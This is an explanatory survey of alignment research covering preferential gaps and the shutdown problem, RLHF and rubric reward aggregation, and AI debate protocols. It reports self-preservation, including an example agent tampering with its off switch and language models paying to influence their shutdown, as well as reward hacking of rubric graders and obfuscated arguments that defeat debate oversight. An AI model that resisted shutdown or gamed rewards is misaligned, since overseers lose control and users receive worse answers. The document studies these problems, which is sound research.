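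A good fit to a utility scale doesn't rule out gaps either, because the random-utility formula can fit a gap as noise. Suppose a model always chooses $3,100 over $3,000, but chooses the car half the time when it is offered against either sum. Suppose also that $3,000 and the car each have a mean utility of 0, and $3,100 has a mean of 0.3. If both sums have a variance of 0.005 and the car has a variance of 4, the formula predicts that the model will choose $3,100 over $3,000 99.9% of the time, but over the car only 56% of the time. These rates are close to the pattern of a gap, even though under the formula every pair of events has a definite order on average.

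This works only when a few isolated options have gaps. If a model firmly ranked the options within each of two large groups but had no preference between the groups, no means and variances would fit its answers well. GPT-4o's 92% accuracy is therefore evidence against gaps of that kind among the 500 events, at least in its forced answers.

The two research groups also use "preference" differently. If a model chooses X 80% of the time, Mazeika and colleagues count X as the preferred option when they test predictions. Thornley and colleagues say that an agent prefers X only if it chooses X every time, so by their definition this model lacks a preference.

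### Agents that have no preference about when they stop

Preferential gaps are central to one proposed solution to the *shutdown problem*, which is how to build capable agents that don't resist being switched off. Soares and colleagues, and later Thornley, proved that agents will often have a reason to cause or prevent their own shutdown if they satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions, one of which is having complete preferences.

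Thornley and colleagues therefore propose training agents to have incomplete preferences. The agent should have preferences between runs of the same length, so that it does useful work, but no preference between runs of different lengths. They call this condition POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories".

Suppose an agent earns money for its user and has no preference between stopping today and stopping tomorrow if it earns $5 either way. If it is indifferent, raising tomorrow's amount to $6 makes it prefer to continue, which gives it a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off today. If it has a preferential gap, the extra dollar doesn't create a preference. An overseer who asked only about the two $5 options would get random choices from both kinds of agent and couldn't tell which was safe. Adding the dollar to one option, as the sweetening test does, would reveal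 the difference.

In practice, an agent would rarely know exactly when it will stop. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone will switch it off today, after it has earned $5. If it runs until tomorrow, it will earn $10. It can pay $1 to tamper with the switch and lower the chance of stopping today to 10%.

| | Earnings if it stops today | Earnings if it stops tomorrow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
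| Leaves the switch alone | $5 | $10 | $5.50 |
| Tampers with the switch | $4 | $9 | $8.50 |

An agent that maximises average earnings will tamper with the switch, but one that compares only runs of the same length will leave it alone, because tampering costs $1 whether the agent stops today or tomorrow.

Thornley and colleagues prove that agents will behave this way if they satisfy POST and several other conditions. One condition is that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. They compare an agent that breaks this rule to a person who decides to settle a question by tossing a coin and then pays to bias it. They think advanced agents will probably satisfy these conditions, but call the argument somewhat speculative.

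### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley and colleagues tested the training method on simple agents in small grids containing coins of different values. In their main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The agent can reach a coin worth 3 only on the longer run, and the best coin it can reach on the shorter run is worth 2.

The agent plays the same grid 64 times in a row without knowing which attempt it is on. The researchers multiply its reward on attempt i by

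0.9^(n − (i − 1)/k),

where n is the number of earlier attempts on which it chose the same length, and k is the number of possible lengths. For example, if an agent has chosen the long run on seven of its first ten attempts, the multiplier for another long run is 0.9², or 0.81, while the multiplier for a short run is 0.9⁻², or 1.23. Because the agent can't keep count, it does best to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

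After 131,072 attempts, the agents pressed the button about half the time. Their choices averaged 0.99 bits of randomness, on a scale from 0 for a fixed choice to 1 for an even split. Agents trained with ordinary rewards almost always pressed the button and averaged 0.20. The first group collected 90% of the coin value available for the length they had chosen, and the ordinary agents collected 94%.

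When the researchers made one length up to ten times as rewarding as the other, the measure of randomness stayed above 0.5. But an agent can score 0.5 while choosing one length 89% of the time. Thornley and colleagues would still call this a lack of preference, while *Utility Engineering* would score it as a clear preference for the length chosen more often.

The choices followed the pattern of a preferential gap. Agents consistently chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but they chose at random between either long run and a short run with a coin worth 1. However, the researchers trained separate agents for each grid, so no single agent faced all three choices. They expect one agent trained on many grids would make the same choices.

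*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. The language models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are much smaller than current frontier models. After training them, the researchers gave them a new kind of problem in which the models could sacrifice something to influence when shutdown happened.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
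|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Share of prompts on which this was the most likely choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The upper row shows that the models still often paid, although the lower row suggests that training almost solved the problem. Qwen's average probability of paying was 30%, far above the zero that the theory predicts for an ideal agent. If it had a 30% chance of paying at each of ten independent opportunities, it would pay at least once 97% of the time. An overseer who recorded only the most likely answer to each prompt would miss this.

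In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. In experiments, however, Cullen and colleagues' neural-network agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents trained with ordinary rewards, depending on the training algorithm. But this measure compares an agent's results only with the best possible for the run length it chose. In the main grid, an agent that always takes the long run can collect a coin worth 3, while one that chooses each length half the time can average only 2.5. Thornley and colleagues deliberately leave this loss out, because rewarding the total would teach the agent to prefer longer runs.

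Thorstad also distinguishes conditional from unconditional preferences, using his dog as an example. The dog would rather eat something unpleasant it has found than leave it, but drops it when he asks. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running but still stop when asked. Forced choices between outcomes would not reveal that it would stop unless some of the choices mentioned the request.

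## Adding up comparisons and rubric scores from AI graders

Developers also use AI systems to judge the work of other AI systems. When they train a model to answer medical questions, for example, no program can check whether a reply is good, and doctors can't read millions of replies. An AI grader can read them all, and a formula turns its judgements into a *reward*, a single number for each reply. Training then makes replies with high rewards more likely.

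The grader usually either compares two replies or answers yes-or-no questions about one. Anything the formula loses when it combines these judgments into a reward matters more than it would in a survey, because training keeps pushing the model towards whatever raises the reward, even if it makes the replies worse.

### Comparisons don't show how much is at stake

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses comparisons, and developers can replace the people with AI graders. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which each reply a has a value u(a), and a grader prefers a to b with probability

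P(a over b) = e^(u(a)) / (e^(u(a)) + e^(u(b))).

How often a reply wins depends only on the difference between the two values. A reply wins 50% of the time if the values are equal, 73% if its value is higher by 1 and 88% if it is higher by 2. A program finds the values that best predict the graders' choices. It then trains a *reward model* to compute such values from the text of a question and a reply.

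Suppose reply A recommends a drug and reply B recommends seeing a doctor. A is worth 1 to 60% of patients. The other 40% have a condition that makes the drug dangerous, and A is worth -10 to them. B is worth 0 to everyone. The graders have each patient's file and always choose the better reply for that patient, but the reward model has only the question and the reply.

A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted value of A is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above that of B. Training therefore teaches the model to recommend the drug. But A's average value is

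0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4.

If the condition only made the drug mildly unpleasant, with a loss of 0.1 instead of 10, A's average value would be 0.56, but every comparison would come out the same. Collecting more comparisons would therefore not reveal which case is real.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls information like the patient's condition *hidden context*, because it affects the judgements but the reward model doesn't receive it. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, although the information helps poorer students far more than it bothers the others. The paper proves that no method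 can always rank options by their average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

### What the fitted values measure

They also prove that standard preference learning ranks options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that essentially scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. If graders compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting values must predict each option's average win rate correctly, since otherwise changing that option's value would improve the fit. Options with higher values have higher predicted win rates, so ranking by value gives the same order as ranking by Borda count.

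So the ranking of A and B can depend on what else the graders compare. Suppose developers add a reply C that is slightly worse than B for everyone.

| | Value for 60% of patients | Value for 40% of patients | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −10 | −3.4 | 60% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| C | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 20% |

B now comes first, as it should, but only by luck. If the loss from A were 0.15 instead of 10, A would be the best reply, with an average value of 0.54, but it would still come second. The Borda count can also reward dishonesty, because a grader who wants A to win can help it by ranking its strongest rival last.

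Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of values for each reply instead of a single value. They tested it on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, with no labels showing which criterion each rater had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm, a standard reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one 25% of the time. With a model that scored each reply near the bottom of its estimated range, this fell to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

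This method shows that graders disagree about a reply, which a single value hides. It can't show whether the loss from the drug is 10 or 0.1, because the comparisons are the same in both cases.

### How much value comparisons can lose

Inconsistent graders can reveal more than consistent ones. Suppose graders choose at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula and the true values for each patient. A then wins 73% of the time for the first group of patients and almost never for the second, or 44% overall. A now ranks below B because graders sometimes choose B when A is slightly better, but almost never choose A when it is much worse. If graders were twice as sensitive to differences in value, A would win 53% of the time and rank first again.

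*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how much value any method must lose when users disagree. It defines a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible groups of users. A perfect method has a distortion of 1. On the paper's scale of values from 0 to 1, A averages 0.60 and B averages 0.91, so a method that chooses A has a ratio of about 1.5 in this case.

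Each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own values, multiplied by a number β that measures how closely choices follow values. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 0.1 more | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
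| 1 | 52% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 |
| 20 | 88% | 10.00 |

With β at 10, even the best method may achieve only a fifth of the possible average value. This happens because an option's chance of winning a comparison is not linear in the difference in value. If it were, we could calculate differences in average value exactly from average win rates.

*Nash learning from human feedback* reaches this limit. It trains a model so that no other mix of replies would beat the model's own more than half the time. Let u be the value of the model's reply to some user and v the value of the best option to that user. The reply's chance of winning minus its chance of losing is at most

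(β/2) × u − c × v, where c = (1 − e^(−β)) / (1 + e^(−β)).

Since the model doesn't lose on average, the average of this expression can't be negative. The best average value is therefore at most β/(2c) times the model's average value, which is the limit above.

When β is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, which is twice the limit. Developers usually restrict how far training can move a model from its starting point, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Gölz and colleagues show that with this restriction, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

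*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the replies that graders compare and those the model would have given before training. Without a mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards is within a constant factor of the best possible method. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by having graders compare the starting model's replies.

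But even the best possible distortion grows with β, and β is infinite for an AI grader that always picks the better reply. Making graders more consistent can therefore make their comparisons less informative about average value.

Recording the hidden context reduces the loss. In the drug example, a reward model given each patient's condition could favour A for 60% of patients and B for the rest, for an average value of 0.6. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that uses each user's membership of known groups, which may overlap. The method still needs only one comparison per user, and with enough users it matches the best general guarantee for every group at once. For a group whose members share a favourite reply, the method's distortion approaches 1. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion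 in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

Developers can also ask how strong a preference is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes measuring this by how much people would be willing to pay.

### Rubrics and their weights

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good reply. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question in a set of medical and scientific questions. An AI grader then answered yes or no for each criterion, and the reward was

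(total weight of the criteria the reply meets) / (total weight of all criteria).

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, so a reply could make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting an important one and an optional one.

Gunjal and colleagues tested their models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Their best rubric-based method scored up to 31% higher than training with a grader that gave each reply an overall mark without a rubric. In this method, the grader read the whole rubric and then gave one overall mark instead of adding up points.

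Adding points can fail even if the grader never makes a mistake. Suppose a reply may give the dosage of a drug, a warning about its dangers, both or neither:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No dosage | 0 | 1 |
| Dosage | −5 | 3 |

An additive score gives d points for the dosage and w points for the warning. Adding the dosage makes a reply worse if it has no warning, so d must be negative, but better if it has one, so d must be positive. No value of d satisfies both conditions, so an additive score can't rank the four replies correctly, let alone reproduce their values.

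If developers make d positive, they reward the most dangerous reply, a dosage without a warning, more than silence, but if they make it negative, they teach the model never to give a dosage. They could solve the problem by adding a criterion for giving both, with −5 points for the dosage, 1 for the warning and another 7 for the combination.

Preferences are *non-separable* if what someone wants on one criterion depends on another. (This is unrelated to whether a prediction market's contract is separable.) Comparing whole replies avoids this problem because a reward model can give each combination its own value, but the comparisons still don't show how much is at stake.

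Voting on several issues has the same weakness, as Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, and later Lacy and Niou, pointed out. Suppose three voters decide whether to approve each of three projects:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter's favourite | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second voter's favourite | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third voter's favourite | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

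Every project passes by two votes to one, but all three voters may rank approving everything last, perhaps because it would bankrupt the town. They can't express this shared opinion on ballots that ask about each project separately. Similarly, three graders might each want a different pair of topics in a reply and agree that covering all three would bury the important advice. If they voted on each topic separately, a majority would still include all three.

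### Higher scores and worse answers

In several experiments from 2026, training on rubrics raised the rubric score while other measures of quality fell. The causes include grading errors, missing criteria and the way the points are added.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated grader mistakes from problems with the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak or a strong AI grader, and checked the results with three frontier models. Of the medical criteria that the weak grader newly marked as satisfied, all three frontier models rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. The most common mistake was accepting a reply that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. With the strong grader, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

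Using a strong grader did not solve the whole problem. When the frontier models judged medical replies, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that missing criteria are the cause. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for containing something, and only about 9% depended on avoiding faults. It is much easier to list what a good reply should mention than every way it could be wrong, vague or too long.

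*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames the addition instead. In its main experiment, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and measured two things. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria by physicians, such as whether the reply clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. The researchers then kept the original criteria and changed other parts of the training:

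| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with replies 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. It was possible to see before training that the reward favored such replies. The researchers edited the untrained model's replies to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

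The table supports both explanations. Changing only the aggregation recovered a third or more of the lost appropriateness, so adding up points clearly caused some of the loss. Missing criteria could explain part of the rest. The researchers also rewrote the groups and added clauses that cancel a group's points for faults such as delaying urgent care, but this brought appropriateness only to 36.8. The score still sums the groups' points, so writing more still raises it.

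The damage also depended on the subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model in both dialogue and writing.

How judgements are combined may matter less in evaluation than in training. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared ways of weighting and combining the same yes-or-no judgements to evaluate replies, and found none consistently better than the others. A likely reason for the difference is that ordinary replies seldom have many minor virtues and one serious omission, whereas training pushes a model toward such replies if they score well.

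Criteria with equal weights may still have unequal influence on the total score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that graders who give partial scores may separate good replies from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. If a grader gives good replies 0.9 and bad ones 0.1 on one criterion, but 0.6 and 0.5 on another, the first criterion affects the total eight times as much.

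### Catching the decline

A developer who sees only the training reward may not notice when quality starts to fall. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked an 8-billion-parameter model as it trained on medical rubrics. On a separate test, the score from the grader used in training rose to 72%, while a stronger grader's score for the same replies peaked at 31.2% about 240 steps into training and then declined.

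Yang and colleagues slowed the decline by ignoring randomly chosen criteria at each step, so that no single trick always raised the score. When they ignored about half, the stronger grader's average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peak scores hardly changed, so developers could get much of the same benefit by stopping training at the right time, if they could afford to use the stronger grader to check, which cost 20 times as much as the training grader.

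In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known faults in the reward to see exactly when a model began to exploit them. In one experiment, they gave a bonus of 0.5 to any reply that praised itself. The model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, while the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. The total reward kept rising, so only someone who recorded the bonus separately could see that the rest of the reward had stopped improving.

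In two of the eight combinations of task and fault, the model never learned to exploit the reward. The model tended to discover a trick sooner if good replies already used it more often than bad ones.

### Richer preference languages

Computer scientists have long had languages for non-separable preferences. In a *CP-net* (conditional preference network), introduced by Boutilier, Brafman and their co-authors, people state what they prefer on each criterion, all else being equal, and which other criteria this depends on. Three statements cover the dosage example:

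- A warning is better than no warning.
- With a warning, giving the dosage is better than not giving it.
- Without a warning, not giving the dosage is better.

Together they imply the correct order: both, warning alone, neither, dosage alone. But a CP-net gives only an order, so it can't show whether the dosage alone is worth −5 or −500.

The computation needed depends on the query. If no criterion depends on itself through a chain of others, a program can quickly find the best combination by settling each criterion after those it depends on. Deciding whether the statements imply that one given combination is better than another is NP-hard, even when every criterion is yes-or-no. With circular dependencies it is PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. For a CP-net without cycles, a program can quickly produce a ranking that agrees with all the statements, which may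 be enough for a reward. But this ranking also orders pairs that the statements leave open.

*Generalised additive utilities* also record how much each combination is worth. They add up scores for small groups of criteria, which can overlap, instead of scores for single criteria. The dosage and the warning would form one group, with the four values in the table above. For twenty yes-or-no criteria, a model that allows every pair to interact needs 211 numbers, while giving every combination its own value would take 1,048,576.

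Once someone has chosen the numbers, a program can score a reply quickly by looking up each group's score and adding the results. Finding the best possible combination is NP-hard in general, but training doesn't require it, because the model proposes replies and the formula only scores them. So, as with disjointness in SNOMED CT, speed doesn't explain the restriction.

The main drawback is that the questions are harder. To find that "dosage alone" is worth −5, a developer could offer a grader a choice between a reply with neither item and a gamble between "both" and "dosage alone". If "neither" is worth 0 and "both" is worth 3, the grader should accept the gamble only if the chance of "both" is at least 62.5%. The developer needs questions like this for each interaction, and an AI grader may not answer them reliably.

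The all-or-nothing groups in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are a simple kind of generalised additive utility, and they remove the need for these questions by assuming the answers. A group made up of the dosage and the warning gives points only when a reply includes both, so a reply with the dosage alone scores the same as one with neither. This removes the reward for the dangerous reply but doesn't penalise it.

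In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) let one criterion control how much another counts. For the dosage example, a rubric could give 2 points for the dosage, 1 for the warning and −7 for a missing warning, with the penalty applied only if the reply gives a dosage. The totals are then 0 for a reply with neither, −5 for the dosage alone, 1 for the warning alone and 3 for both.

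Their method also allows for an unsure grader. Suppose a reply should get full credit for using evidence only if its facts are right, and should otherwise keep 20% of that credit. If the grader is 90% sure that the reply uses evidence well but only 30% sure that its facts are right, the credit is

0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.40,

instead of 0.9. When criteria depend on one another in complicated ways, direct calculation of the exact credit takes exponential time. Lv and colleagues use an approximation that takes time proportional to the number of criteria and links, and is exact if no criterion depends directly on more than one other.

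With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on 500 HealthBench conversations from 56.7 to 62.9. A strict version, in which failing one criterion cancelled all credit for any criteria that depended on it, scored only 54.6. Under strict rules, a single mistaken "no" from the grader can cancel credit that the reply deserved.

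## Debate and other protocols that reduce a hard question to small ones

A rubric turns one hard question, such as whether a reply is good, into many small ones, and a grader answers all of them. In a debate, a limited judge has to answer only one small question. Two AI systems argue about the hard question and keep narrowing the dispute until what remains is simple enough for the judge to settle.

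*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second claims that a certain function now returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one step, which calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version works differently. A person can now settle the dispute by checking the version, without reading the program.

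In debate, the judge is permitted to answer only a small set of questions, and the debaters choose which one. What the overseer learns therefore depends on whether an honest debater can find a question whose answer exposes the flaw in the opponent's argument.

### Debate between all-powerful systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. They proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge limited to polynomial time can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much harder problems, such as whether the first player can force a win in certain board games. A debate about such a game can be a match between the debaters, and if both play perfectly, the judge only has to look at the final position.

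The judge can also decide after reading very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called cross-examination. Suppose the question is what a circuit with 1,048,576 logic gates will output. One debater writes down the value of every gate. The other either accepts the list or names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads 20 bits for the gate's number and three more for the claimed values of the gate and its inputs. If the claimed output is wrong, at least one gate's listed value doesn't follow from its inputs, so an honest critic always has one to name.

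For every problem a debate can decide efficiently, the judge provably needs to read only about log n bits, where n is the length of the input. If the answer depends on the whole input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, because someone who reads k bits can choose among at most 2ᵏ places to look. The debaters do the rest of the work, and the general result assumes they have unlimited computing power.

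### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, so a critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments.

The standard example is a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. A debater claims that the number is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't, but no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these claims is false. The critic picks a range, and the debater divides it into ten again. After about 300 rounds, a single candidate is left, which the judge checks by division. A critic who guesses each time has about a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of ending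 at a factor.

The judge could settle this question by running the fast test, but many hard questions have no such shortcut. The query language contains a question that would expose the flaw, but nobody can tell which one it is, so the failure stays hidden.

In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem by requiring the debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. A critic can then find a mistake with a reasonable amount of work. But the debaters can no longer skip the parts that nobody disputes, which was the main reason to break the question down.

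### Prover-estimator debate

The same three researchers introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025. The critic becomes an *estimator*, which only has to judge how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The *prover* answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover commits to calling this probability too high, too low or about right. It also divides the question into a few subclaims, with an agreed rule for combining them.
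3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
5. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

The prover gains whatever the estimator loses. Each round compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the one its new answers imply. Suppose the estimator gave a claim 90%, the prover called this too high, and the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. The prover then gains 0.3 on average, times the round's weight. If it had called the 90% too low, it would have lost the same amount. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's first probability.

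This helps with obfuscated arguments because the estimator can defeat one without finding the mistake. Suppose the prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives a 10% probability to each of the ten combinations with a single false subclaim, so each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true but the main claim has a 0% chance. Whichever subclaim the prover picks, it can't improve on the estimator's 90%, so it gains nothing on average from "too high" or "too low".

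This works only because the estimator reports joint probabilities. If the protocol accepted only a separate probability for each of the ten subclaims, ten answers of 90% would be consistent with any probability for the main claim between 0% and 90%. Treating the subclaims as independent would give 35%. But joint probabilities take a lot of computation. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and the theorem's limit on the estimator's computation grows more than eightfold with each additional subclaim. The method therefore suits arguments that divide into a few parts at a time.

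### What the stability condition assumes

Because the estimator can express doubt, it can also defeat a good argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true. The estimator could still give each one 90% and the main claim 0%. It would be wrong by only ten percentage points on any subclaim the prover picked, so the prover would gain little by exposing the error.

The theorem therefore assumes that the honest prover's argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρ × ε. This has to hold however the errors are correlated. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate the idea with an AI that claims most of the papers on a subject support a certain assumption. The table applies it to 99 papers:

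| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers must support the assumption, and all do | 1 of 99 | 99 | 970,299 |
| A majority must support it, and 50 do | 1 of 50 | 50 | 125,000 |
| A majority must support it, and 66 do | 17 of 66 | 3.9 | 59 |

In the last row, the conclusion changes only if at least 17 of the 66 supporting papers are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, each paper has an error probability of 17/66, so ρ is 66/17. The last column matters for arguments with three levels of subclaims, because small errors can grow by a factor of ρ at each level.

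The theorem covers questions for which people could, in principle, check an argument for the correct answer, whether it is yes or no. For an argument with d levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things:

- If an honest prover knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable at every step, it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and limits the prover's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly.

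A prover therefore gets the most reward by answering correctly. The paper concludes that if the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then responds nearly as well as it can, the prover will answer more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. The small number ε also sets how closely the assumptions must hold. For 95% accuracy, ε is 1%. With three levels and a ρ of 4, missing answers to subclaims and unstable arguments may then each occur on at most one question in 25,600. Training would also have to bring both systems within about 1/25,600 of their best possible rewards.

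The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice. It shows that a good enough estimator exists, but training would have to find it. An earlier version of the paper contained an error because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun found the mistake, corrected the definition to use marginals, and joined the paper as authors.

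The theorem doesn't cover arguments whose conclusion depends on each of many steps, such as a long mathematical proof. A prover that has only an argument of this kind can lose even if both systems correctly identify its answer as right. The protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable in this way, so it rejects both. Rejecting both is safer than accepting both, but the overseer learns little from a rejection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical steps to a proof-checking program and debate only the rest. The theorem also treats human judgement as correct by definition, so it doesn't protect against people's systematic mistakes.

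### Random checks instead of probabilities

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions, but Li and colleagues designed a protocol whose guarantee holds for each question separately. The prover marks each subclaim true or false. The critic then calculates ρ, and the prover loses if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, the critic picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

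Suppose the prover marks 66 of the 99 papers as supporting the assumption, but fewer than 50 really do. At least 17 of the 66 marks must be false, so a mark chosen at random from the 66 has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of being false. With three such levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 59 chance of exposing the prover, and 174 debates would expose the prover at least once with 95% probability.

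This critic doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, or even how likely each is to be false. The protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, so the richer answers are unnecessary for these problems. Each debater also does best by being honest, whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that can use human judgement only by asking people questions needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgements to check an argument of this kind reliably. Using fewer would require additional knowledge of how people reach their judgements. A classical theorem gets around a similar limit by examining the program that produces the answers, but no one has such a program for human judgement.

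Researchers are also questioning other assumptions behind debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) examines whether one prover could replace the two debaters. It points out that the 2018 result still holds when the judge relies on a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect, while the best-known theorem about single provers does not. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) studies protocols in which the overseer can return an AI to an earlier point in the conversation and continue differently. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that early work assumed the AI could already solve the problem, and argues that the theory should focus on how the AI learns to solve it.

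### Accepting a claim only after passed checks

People often have to judge a single AI's answer, with no opponent to criticise it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose that the user accept a claim only after it has passed enough checks, however persuasive the explanation sounds. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI replies.

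Let q be the largest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and let c be the smallest chance that the user performs it correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The user starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by q̄ after each passed check. The user accepts the claim if the score reaches 1/δ and rejects it as soon as a check fails. Zhang and colleagues prove that the user then accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the AI adapts its answers to earlier checks. The user accepts a true claim with probability at least the product of a × c over all rounds, where a is the chance that an honest AI supplies what the check needs.

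These two guarantees can conflict. In the main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no clashes, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements from a list of 100. If one requirement fails, each check has a 1% chance of selecting it. With c at 90% and δ at 5%, the schedule must pass 332 checks. But the organiser can make a mistake on each check, so the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is at most 0.9³³², which is practically zero. A claim that 100 requirements all hold has a ρ of 100, so it is hard to confirm by sampling.

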